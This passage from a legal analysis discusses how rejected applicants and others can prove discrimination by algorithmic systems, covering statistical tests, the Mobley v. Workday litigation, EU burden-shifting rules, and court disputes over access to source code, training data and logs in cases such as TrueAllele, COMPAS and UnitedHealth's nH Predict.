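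Employers can argue that the right doesn't apply if a recruiter makes the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right would probably still not apply if a recruiter seriously reviews each application.

Enforcing the right can also take a lot of persistence. The Austrian woman won before the data protection regulator and a national court, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had told her enough. She had to go to court again, and the case then reached the Court of Justice.

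## What must be proved in a discrimination case?

Once Carol Denby knows which program scored her, she still has to show that its use broke the law. She is unlikely to find evidence that anyone at the vendor or the employer wanted to exclude older people, so she would probably rely on disparate impact.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex, religion and national origin, sets out this kind of claim in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice has unequal effects. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

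Denby's claim falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which is easier on employers. Her first step is the same, but the employer then only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It doesn't matter whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### Showing unequal effects

Denby first has to say which practice she is challenging. She then compares selection rates. The program from the previous section advances 30 percent of younger applicants and 24 percent of equally qualified older ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80. Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the program's ratio is just high enough to avoid this. The guidelines concern race, sex and ethnicity, but statisticians can calculate the same ratio for age.

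Courts also want to know whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose the program screened 1,000 people in each age group and advanced 300 younger and 240 older applicants, or 27 percent overall. If age made no difference, the gap between the two rates would still vary randomly, with a standard error of √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 2 percentage points. The actual gap of 6 points is about three standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 400 times. Courts commonly look for at least two standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 20 times.

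The two tests can disagree, as these invented figures show.

| Applicants in each group | Younger people advanced | Older people advanced | Ratio of rates | Gap in standard errors | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 0.95 | 2.3 | 2% |

With 50 applicants in each group, the ratio of selection rates is well below four-fifths, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, a gap of 1.5 percentage points is statistically significant even though the ratio is close to one. A vendor that processes millions of applications will produce statistically significant differences in almost every comparison, so the parties will probably argue about whether a difference is large enough to matter and what caused it.

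The choice of which applicants to compare can matter more than the test. Suppose a program advances 40 percent of applicants for one job and 10 percent for another, regardless of age. If 800 younger people apply for the first job and 200 for the second, 340 advance. If 200 older people apply for the first and 800 for the second, 160 advance. Across both jobs, older applicants advance at 0.47 times the rate of younger ones, even though the program treats both groups identically. Denby's statistician would therefore have to compare people who applied for the same or similar jobs, and would need data detailed enough to do so.

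### Justifications and alternatives

If the two groups were white and Black applicants, Title VII would apply. An employer usually defends a selection test with a validation study. It might score 400 payroll clerks it already employs and check whether those with higher scores make fewer errors. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected a paper company's defence of its employment tests partly because its validation study had compared the test results with supervisors' vague and subjective rankings of their workers.

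A learned score can have a similar weakness. If developers trained the program on recruiters' past hiring decisions, a high score may mean only that an applicant resembles people recruiters liked. The employer would need separate evidence that such people do the job better.

If the employer proves that the score is useful, the plaintiff can propose an alternative, such as a second model that predicts errors just as well but advances 28 percent of Black applicants and 29 percent of white ones. Kim and Eisler point out that developers can often produce such models by removing a feature correlated with race, retraining on more representative data or using a simpler method. They cite research suggesting that many models can make a given prediction about equally well. But the plaintiff's expert would need suitable data to build a rival model and show that it works.

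### Do opaque systems defeat these claims?

Many legal scholars expected machine learning to make disparate impact harder to prove. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in 2016 that employers could often justify a model simply because it predicts something useful about workers, which is what its developers designed it to do. Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that the legal test was "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring. Ifeoma Ajunwa added in 2021 that opaque software and trade secrets make these claims harder to bring, and she proposed mandatory audits.

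Kim and Eisler think this has it backwards, and that the law suits algorithms better than it suits human recruiters. They give three reasons.

- Algorithms are consistent. A recruiter may judge the same résumé differently before and after lunch, whereas a program applies the same criteria with the same weights. Even a language model that includes some randomness produces stable patterns across many applicants.
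- Algorithms are replicable. An expert can run the program again, change one input and measure the difference. She can do the same with a proposed alternative.
- Algorithms are "flat". A recruiter's decision mixes stated criteria, unconscious bias, office culture and mood. A model has one set of inputs and one set of weights, so there are no competing motives to separate.

In the 2011 case *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, about 1.5 million women tried to sue the retailer together over pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them proceed as a class because Wal-Mart had left the decisions to thousands of managers, and the women had not identified a common way in which those managers used their discretion. By contrast, a program that scores every applicant looks much more like a single practice.

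The argument is convincing about unequal effects, because an expert can measure them from the applications, the results and each applicant's group without understanding the model's internal calculations. A recruiter's reasoning is also hidden, and an expert can't rerun it on 10,000 test résumés as she could with a model.

Kim and Eisler's argument is weaker on justification. They expect a company to struggle if it can't explain why its model uses particular features, but a validation study can show that scores predict performance without explaining why. Barocas and Selbst's worry therefore still applies when an employer has good evidence about performance. An employer that has never collected such evidence can't rely on the model's sophistication in its place.

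An algorithm's decisions can also be replicated only if someone has kept the program. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors argued in 2018 that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, provided that developers preserve the training data and record their choices, including which outcome the model predicts and which inputs it may use. Without those records, an algorithm's decisions can be as hard to examine as a human recruiter's.

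Suppose Denby applied in March, the vendor retrained its model in June, and she sued the following year. Running the current version on her application would show only how it scores her now, so to learn how the model scored her in March, her expert needs the March version, the employer's settings at the time, the job description, and the application as the program received it. If the vendor relied on another company's language model that is no longer available, even the vendor may be unable to reproduce that score.

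Employers that use the same program may not be using the same hiring practice. If 500 employers use the same scoring model but choose their own cutoffs, an expert can hold the cutoff constant and test the shared model. If the program instead learns from each employer's past hiring, it could disadvantage older people at one company and not at another. An expert could still reproduce every result, but a court would have to decide whether she was studying one practice or 500. It is even harder when recruiters see a score and then make their own decisions, because the scores may show no age disparity even when the hiring decisions do.

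Kim and Eisler see the difficulty of detecting discrimination as the main obstacle, so they propose remedies such as testing software with fictitious applicants. They regard doubts about whether vendors can be liable as secondary, but Derek Mobley needed 17 months and a second complaint to get past that question in his suit against Workday.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable?

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer he had hoped to work for. The company told Fortune (2025) that its customers "maintain full control and human oversight" of hiring.

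In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but let Mobley amend it. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reported that Lin thought his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. Mobley's second complaint added details about his applications and argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC argued that Workday acts as an employment agency when it decides which candidates to pass on to employers.

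Lin rejected the employment agency theory in July 2024 because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates, but accepted that the company could be the employers' agent. As the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. By contrast, Lin said, a spreadsheet's maker would not be the agent of an employer that used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the oldest.

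She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she reasoned that the number, variety and timing of Mobley's rejections, together with his allegation that Workday trained its tools on biased data, made it plausible that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. One man's rejections can't establish a difference between groups, but at this stage he needed only a plausible allegation.

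### One practice or thousands?

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let the age claim go ahead for applicants aged 40 and over. The order describes two Workday products. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from an application, compares them with the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday Assessment Connector allegedly learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends similar people less often. Workday said at the hearing that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this.

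Workday argued that it makes no employment recommendations, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and held that a "low" skills match could count as the denial of a recommendation. She limited the collective to people whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending that they be hired. In addition, either the employer must have received that result or Workday's software must have rejected the applicant automatically.

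Workday also argued that employers choose which features to switch on and that the effects could differ between them. Lin replied that the group's definition already excluded applicants whom the AI had not assessed. Differences between employers did not defeat the claim at this stage, because statistics could show the net effect of a shared system. The group could also include applicants who were not qualified for the job, because an applicant who had to compete on unequal terms could seek an order stopping the practice. Qualifications could still affect the right to damages.

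Kim and Eisler treat this ruling as evidence that an algorithm supplies the single practice missing in the Wal-Mart case. But at that stage Mobley only had to allege a unified policy, and Lin said Workday could try to disprove it later.

The case then grew. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that Lin let the collective include people scored by HiredScore, a product that Workday acquired in 2024, after the suit began. In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination. In December Lin approved a plan for notifying potential members of the collective.

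### The rulings and filings of 2026

Workday next argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have taken that view, so Denby's federal claim would probably fail in the states they cover. Workday said that the California ruling Lin had relied on deferred to the EEOC's reading of the statute, and that the Supreme Court ended such automatic deference in 2024. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. HR Dive reports that she thought the Supreme Court's decision didn't affect the California ruling.

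Workday asked to appeal before a final judgment. Lin refused in July, ruling that an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday can raise the issue again after the final judgment, so the age claim could succeed at trial and still fail on appeal.

Lin's June ruling strengthened the claims under California law. Defence lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in their summary, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable. But Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. The plaintiffs' victory on indirect signs of disability was limited,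 because Workday had objected only that they lacked permission to add the theory, as Duane Morris lawyers note in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim, based on a Workday witness, that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. These totals include applications and offers at employers that had not switched on the disputed features. The plaintiffs also argue that software could have inferred Mobley's race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

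Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, it opposes the proposed classes. The three disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, a similar tool called Spotlight, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that the features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and Workday says that their recruiters, not Workday, decided whom to reject.

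In the other filing, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The company says there is "no evidence" that its AI ever assessed the overwhelming majority of them. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, applicants got the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply.

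That comparison is weak evidence that the software is fair. Most applications fail anyway, so a better test is whether older applicants fared worse than similar younger ones when the features were on. But Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data from Workday contained no ages. If so, that is a serious gap, and the ages of the 15,000 members can't fill it without comparable information about younger applicants. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years or work experience to estimate age when sending notices. A similar estimate might support a statistical comparison, but someone would have to show that it was accurate enough.

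Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The latest account of the case, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), is dated November 25 and mentions no ruling on either. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually. Bussing guesses that Workday wants to narrow the case until it can settle. If the case settles, a court may never decide whether the software discriminates.

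### The federal retreat

The federal government once supported Mobley but has since changed its policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts". The order also directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing the relevant laws, including Title VII (Chang, 2026). On June 9, 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion on whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler report that the administration indicated in the opinion that it would stop pursuing these claims.

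Neither document repeals Title VII or stops private plaintiffs from suing, and a later president can reverse both. The EEOC could still bring a case like the one against iTutorGroup, because the agency alleged that the company had deliberately programmed age limits into its software. The retreat matters most for learned scores that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Those are also the cases where an agency's power to demand records from many employers would help most.

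Defendants may try similar constitutional arguments in court. They could argue that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution restricts heavily. This argument is weaker against age claims, because the Constitution gives the government much more freedom to classify people by age. Kim and Eisler point out that if an expert finds that a model disadvantages Black applicants, the developer may need to take race into account to fix it, which recent Supreme Court rulings make legally riskier.

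Some states are moving the other way. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Applicants there must still prove that discrimination occurred.

### The shifted burden in Europe

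The closest equivalent in European Union law is indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. EU directives on race, sex and employment also shift the burden of proof. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it didn't discriminate.

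The European rule helps the claimant more than the American one does. In an American disparate impact case, Denby must persuade the court that a practice caused the unequal effects before the employer has to justify that practice. In Europe, a strong enough suspicion of discrimination can require the employer to prove that it did not discriminate.

The EU Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque system in 1989, in a dispute at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, where women could not tell how the company had calculated their pay supplements. The court held that if a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system was not discriminatory. An unexplained hiring score presents much the same problem, but rejected applicants seldom know one another, so they cannot easily compare results the way colleagues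 can compare pay.

Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in her forties, ran into this difficulty in Germany. A company rejected her twice without an interview, although her qualifications matched its advertisement, and wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to provide any information as one factor in deciding whether to presume discrimination.

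The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in 2018 that this protection falls short for algorithms. Victims usually lack access to the data and models they need to raise the presumption, and an employer may be able to justify unequal results by showing that its predictions are accurate. Hacker proposed filling the gap with the audits and access rights in data protection law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell added in 2021 that European courts have no consistent standard for how large a disparity must be or which groups to compare, so even a claimant with good statistics can't be sure they will be enough.

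These criticisms apply most strongly when an individual challenges a learned score. Italian trade unions had an easier case against the food delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's software ranked riders partly by reliability, and higher-ranked riders could choose their shifts first. Riders who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time lost ranking points, even if they were on strike. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found this discriminatory and awarded €50,000, because Deliveroo had not produced enough evidence about how the ranking worked to rebut the presumption. The unions did not need the source code or thousands of riders' scores, because the riders already knew the rule.

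## Who controls the evidence, and when do courts order it disclosed?

Unlike the Deliveroo riders, Carol Denby doesn't know the rule behind her score. The vendor and the employers hold the scores, the settings and the design records, so she has to ask a court to order their disclosure.

She must first explain why the information she wants is relevant. If she asks for every applicant's score and age, the vendor may reply that she has no evidence of unequal scores, even though she needs the scores to find out whether she is right. Cen and colleagues, who studied 13 disputes, or groups of related disputes, over AI and older automated systems, call this a "Catch-22". A claimant can't justify access without information that only the other side has, and the other side needn't provide it until she justifies access. Their term "privatization of proof" refers to cases in which a private company controls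 the evidence and can demand a justification that nobody outside the company can give.

Denby can sometimes escape this trap, because she only has to show that the scores are relevant to her claim, which is much less than proving that they are biased. Mahon Scoles notes that courts interpret relevance generously, but that most also expect the person requesting evidence to explain its relevance with "precision or particularity". That is difficult for someone who knows little about a program, and companies have several standard arguments that she has failed to do it.

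### Arguments that the claimant doesn't need access

One argument against disclosure is that a description of the method is enough. TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA from crime scenes, calculates how many times more likely the DNA data would be if a suspect's DNA were in the mixture than if it were not. In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, the defence wanted to check TrueAllele's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, for mistakes. A trial judge ordered disclosure, but an appeals court reversed the order. The defence expert had explained in a statement why she needed the code, but the appeals court thought that her evident understanding of the method, along with published articles and patents, weakened her claim to need it.

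A description of a method can't show whether the code carries it out correctly. It also leaves out many design choices. For example, a hiring vendor could truthfully write that its program compares an applicant's experience with the job's requirements, without mentioning that it treats more than 25 years of experience as a poor match.

Another argument against disclosure is that studies have already shown that a program works. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighted its factors and which population it had compared him with. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that he already had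 enough information, because he could see his scores and check the facts about his criminal history used to calculate them, and because studies from other states had found the program reasonably accurate. The court also relied heavily on publications by the developer, Northpointe, which kept the weights secret.

Loomis can't learn from a study of average accuracy whether his own score was right, or whether it would have been lower if he had lived in another neighbourhood. One of the studies the court relied on came from New York, and nobody had completed one for Wisconsin. The court acknowledged these problems, but it required a written warning to sentencing judges in future cases rather than giving Loomis access.

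Companies also argue that a human made the decision, so the program is irrelevant. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, sued the insurer State Farm in 2022, alleging that its software led to slower and more demanding treatment of Black customers' claims. They had a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black customers were 39 percent more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. The survey helped them survive a motion to dismiss. State Farm replied that individual employees decide how to handle each claim. If so, it would also be harder for the plaintiffs to sue as a class.

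The judge limited the first phase of discovery to identifying State Farm's tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, and its witnesses confirmed that it used nearly two dozen tools. When the plaintiffs asked whether the tools made predictions or could detect bias, State Farm's lawyers objected that the questions went beyond the first phase. The company then asked the court to decide on the class action using this limited evidence. It also argued that the plaintiffs couldn't tell from overall racial disparities whether software or employees had caused them. To separate the two, the plaintiffs needed records of what each tool recommended for each claim and what the employee then did, which State Farm had not produced. In June 2025 the court rejected State Farm's request and ordered a second phase of discovery.

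The insurer UnitedHealth made a similar argument about nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care older patients need after leaving hospital. Families of patients who lost coverage sued in November 2023, alleging that the program overrode doctors and that managers disciplined employees who let nursing-home stays differ from its predictions by more than 1 percent. The families put its error rate at about 90 percent, but this figure comes from denials that patients appealed, and the families say only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide and that doctors make the decisions.

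This defence makes the program's role more important, because the surviving claims are for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's policies promised that doctors and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions, so the court has to find out whether they did. UnitedHealth proposed limiting discovery to the named patients at first and extending it to everyone else only if the named patients' claims survived. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2025), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the federal court in Minnesota refused. If the named patients' claims had survived the first stage, they would have had to go through discovery and summary judgment twice.

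The patients then asked Elkins to compel UnitedHealth to produce evidence, and she ruled on March 9, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that she granted at least part of six of their seven categories of requests. According to Cen and colleagues, she refused to order disclosure of the program's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines. That may not hurt the patients much. To show that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement, they need its code less than they need internal messages, staff targets and figures on how often doctors overruled it. An applicant who alleges that a score is biased against older people has a much greater need to test the program that produced it.

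The plaintiffs won the order but didn't get the documents quickly. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company got an extra month to hand over tens of thousands of documents, because the records were voluminous and complex and covered nearly a decade. In May both sides asked the court to postpone later deadlines, and it did so in the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August they were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows.

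Sometimes a human does make the decision, and if a recruiter never opened Denby's score, the program didn't keep her from getting the job. Mahon Scoles found that courts are less willing to order disclosure about an algorithm when people have the final say. But the company usually holds the evidence of whether those people used their own judgement. In a Connecticut housing case, a landlord had set up a tenant-screening program so that its leasing staff saw only that the program had found a criminal record, not what the record contained. The courts treated the landlord as the decision-maker, although its staff had no details to judge.

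### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

A company may also object that disclosure would harm it or third parties. The *New York Times* and other newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on their articles without permission. This is a copyright case, but people injured by a chatbot may need similar evidence, and few could spend as much as the newspapers to get it.

OpenAI withheld the contents of its training data on commercial grounds. It let the newspapers search the data only on two virtual machines under its control. In November 2024, after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers couldn't use the results to trace where their articles had appeared. OpenAI blamed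 the newspapers' handling of the machine.

The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, which the company called unreasonably burdensome. Both sides eventually agreed on a search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. The search puts more of the work on OpenAI, which knows the data better, but it can miss articles that another website paraphrased.

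The newspapers also wanted records of ChatGPT's answers, which could show how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI objected that disclosing them would violate its users' privacy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a legal privilege for conversations with AI. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve records it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That duty mostly ended in September, and in December the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI's objections delayed and narrowed disclosure but didn't prevent it, and the newspapers got these records two years after they sued.

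### How often courts refuse

Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal cases in which the two sides disputed access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The legal test each court used for scientific evidence made little difference. Some courts ask whether experts generally accept a method, while others also consider whether it can be tested and how often it makes mistakes. Courts refused disclosure in 12 of 13 disputes under the main version of the first test, and in three of four under the second, although the second might seem to favour disclosure.

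A New Jersey appeals court went the other way in the 2021 case *State v. Pickett*. The prosecution pointed to many studies of TrueAllele and to earlier rulings that had accepted it. The court noted that either Cybergenetics, which makes the program, or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed articles. The court called the earlier rulings a "house of cards" because they had relied on the same evidence without questioning it. All the studies also predated the version used against Pickett.

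The defence also had an example of what an inspection could find. Experts who inspected the source code of FST, another DNA program that used a similar method, discovered that it left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody had learned this from the documentation. The experts could inspect FST only because a federal judge had ordered its disclosure in another case. The other two courts that ordered access to TrueAllele, a federal court and one in Virginia, also heard about errors that experts had found in comparable software.

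This suggests that one way out of the Catch-22 is to show that similar software has contained a hidden error, but someone must first get access to that software.

Denby's chances are better than three in 24. People charged with crimes generally have narrower rights to discovery than people who bring civil suits. The TrueAllele defendants also wanted source code specifically, and the company that held it was not a party to their cases. Mahon Scoles looked at federal rulings since 2015 on requests for evidence about algorithms or AI. Judges granted all or part of the request in 35 disputes, about two-thirds of the total, and refused in 18. In eleven of the refusals, the reason was that the person asking had not explained why the evidence was relevant. In only three was it the burden of producing the evidence.

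Her results include a 2021 case in which a federal judge in New York let an expert for parole applicants examine the comparison data behind COMPAS and the statistical models for two of its scales. Loomis had asked for much the same information and did not get it. The parole applicants had brought a civil class action, and their expert could explain what each item would help to test.

For civil cases that reach discovery, Mahon Scoles's evidence is stronger than the TrueAllele figures, and it supports her view that access is a smaller problem than many fear. But many of the disputes she counted were between companies, such as BlackBerry's patent suit against Facebook, and these companies can pay for lawyers and experts who know what to request. Her search also couldn't include people who never asked for evidence, or who settled before a judge ruled. Cen and colleagues chose most of their cases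 from a textbook, news reports and their own knowledge, so their examples don't show how often refusals happen.

### Seven kinds of access

Source code and models get most of the attention in these disputes. Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies usually have and claimants lack:

- the model, or at least a way to enter information and see the result
- the data that developers used to train and test it
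- documents that explain design decisions
- logs of what the system did in use
- people with the expertise to examine it
- enough computing power to run tests
- the software tools and other infrastructure that make testing practical.

A claimant doesn't need all seven, because one kind of access can often replace another. Denby's expert could look for age bias by rerunning applications with different graduation dates, which requires the employer's settings but not the source code. If the vendor refused to let her use the program, she might be able to check for bias using records of past applicants' qualifications, scores and ages.

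In another example from Cen and colleagues, a publisher suspects that a developer trained a language model on its articles. The publisher could test models released before and after an article appeared. If only the later ones can reproduce the text, the developer probably copied it. If the older models have been retired, the developer could let the publisher search the training data instead. Cen and colleagues use this idea in a three-part test they propose for judges.

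Claimants can be given plenty of substitute evidence that still doesn't answer their question. In Houston, teachers challenged a program that rated them by their students' test results. Their expert saw part of the source code but couldn't reproduce a single teacher's score without the data, because each score depended on the results of teachers and students across the state. In Derek Mobley's case, Workday offered data it had used to train its software, but that data wouldn't show how applicants of different ages had fared.

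Plaintiffs can also lack expert testimony. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, and for almost two years no human took part in the decisions. In a suit against the contractors who built it, the court excluded the plaintiffs' expert on algorithms because their lawyers had not followed the rules for disclosing his opinions. The best evidence about errors came from a review that no individual plaintiff could have done, in which the state's auditor general examined more than 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud.

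Other evidence was never created or has been deleted, so no judge can order anyone to disclose it. In the Connecticut housing case, the screening company recorded race only for applicants it had matched with a criminal record, so the plaintiffs couldn't compare how often it flagged applicants of different races. In Idaho, disabled people who challenged a program that had cut their care budgets obtained its training data, its formula and the results for each person, and the court ordered the state to redesign the program. But when they asked for tests of its accuracy and bias, they learned that the state had never done any. Every day, Canadian immigration officials deleted the spreadsheets they had used to review visa applications.

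Cen and colleagues point out that this can reward companies for not testing their systems. If a vendor measures age bias, for example, it creates a document that claimants could use against it in court.

Claimants also depend on the other side to search its own files properly. In a copyright suit by authors against Meta, the company's representative testified that Meta could find no evidence of what it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta later produced an employee's download logs. The authors learned about an internal database only because a document they received contained a link to it. In November 2025, five months after Meta had won the main ruling in the case, the court ordered the company to search that database.

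### Do claimants with access win?

*Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart's study of 168 cases, compares results with and without access to evidence. A case counts as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the claimant, a court order or a regulator's finding against the defendant.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
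| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

Among resolved cases, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence, but in only one of the 11 where they had none. That one success was in a dispute over California's unemployment system, which mistakenly locked many people out of their benefits. Officials reversed course because of public anger and pressure from legislators. Four claimants received a detailed explanation of the decision but no access to evidence, and all four failed. This is consistent with the argument that an explanation alone doesn't let people challenge a decision, although four cases are too few to establish it.

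These figures don't show that access causes success, and Stewart doesn't claim they do. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and judges are more likely to grant specific, well-supported requests. Suppose 109 claimants have good evidence when they sue and 11 have almost none. Judges give the first group access because their requests are precise, and defendants settle with them because their claims are strong. The results could look just like Stewart's even if the disclosed documents never changed an outcome. Claimants who get access and find nothing may also drop their cases, which would remove some failures from the count.

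The definition of partial access makes this problem worse. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50, and as having no access if they could say only that it was biased. A claimant could therefore move from no access to partial access by writing a more specific complaint, without receiving any documents. More than half of the successes are in the partial-access group.

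Stewart also coded every case alone. Recoding 50 of them two weeks later gave the same answer on access in 47, which shows consistency but can't reveal a mistake that the same person would make twice. Some of the choices are doubtful:

- Three of the failures without access are cases against Uber and Lyft in which arbitration agreements kept the dispute out of court. Lack of evidence doesn't explain why they failed.
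- All six failures with full access are suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that protects websites from many claims over what users post. But the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under an anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230. In another, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the only evidence of how the recommendations worked was a screenshot, according to a commentator whom Cen and colleagues cite.
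- Stewart lists *People v. Wakefield*, a New York DNA case, as one in which the court required disclosure of source code. According to Cen and colleagues, the court held that questioning TrueAllele's developer was enough.
- Some entries are not lawsuits at all, such as Amazon's decision to abandon a hiring program after an internal review.

Only 11 cases in the group without access were resolved, so a few such choices matter a great deal. The totals also differ between the study's tables, with 10 failures without access in one and 12 in another. The study shows how few claimants without evidence succeed, but not how many of them would have won with it.

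### What defendants can fairly object to

Some secrets deserve protection. A competitor with a program's source code could copy years of work, and people who knew exactly how an insurer detects fraud could avoid detection. Disclosure can also compromise other people's privacy. Most people whose ChatGPT conversations were among the 20 million logs had nothing to do with the newspapers' dispute. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because users may describe their illness, employer and family in a single message.

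Disclosure can also be expensive. In the MiDAS litigation, one state department estimated that complying with a request could cost more than $1 million, and the unemployment agency estimated that having lawyers check contractors' emails would cost $1.5 million. If a suspicion were enough to demand disclosure, some people would sue mainly to search for a better claim, and companies might settle to avoid the expense. The requirement to explain relevance protects defendants from such requests, which judges call fishing expeditions, but it also stops some people with good claims.

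But a company's estimate of the burden can depend on how it chooses to do the work. The Michigan agency proposed to open each claimant's record in MiDAS, print every screen and scan the pages. The contractors' lawyers replied that a single database query could extract the same information. The judge couldn't settle the technical question without advice from both sides' computer staff, but made clear that the agency couldn't use its control of the system to make production as burdensome as possible.

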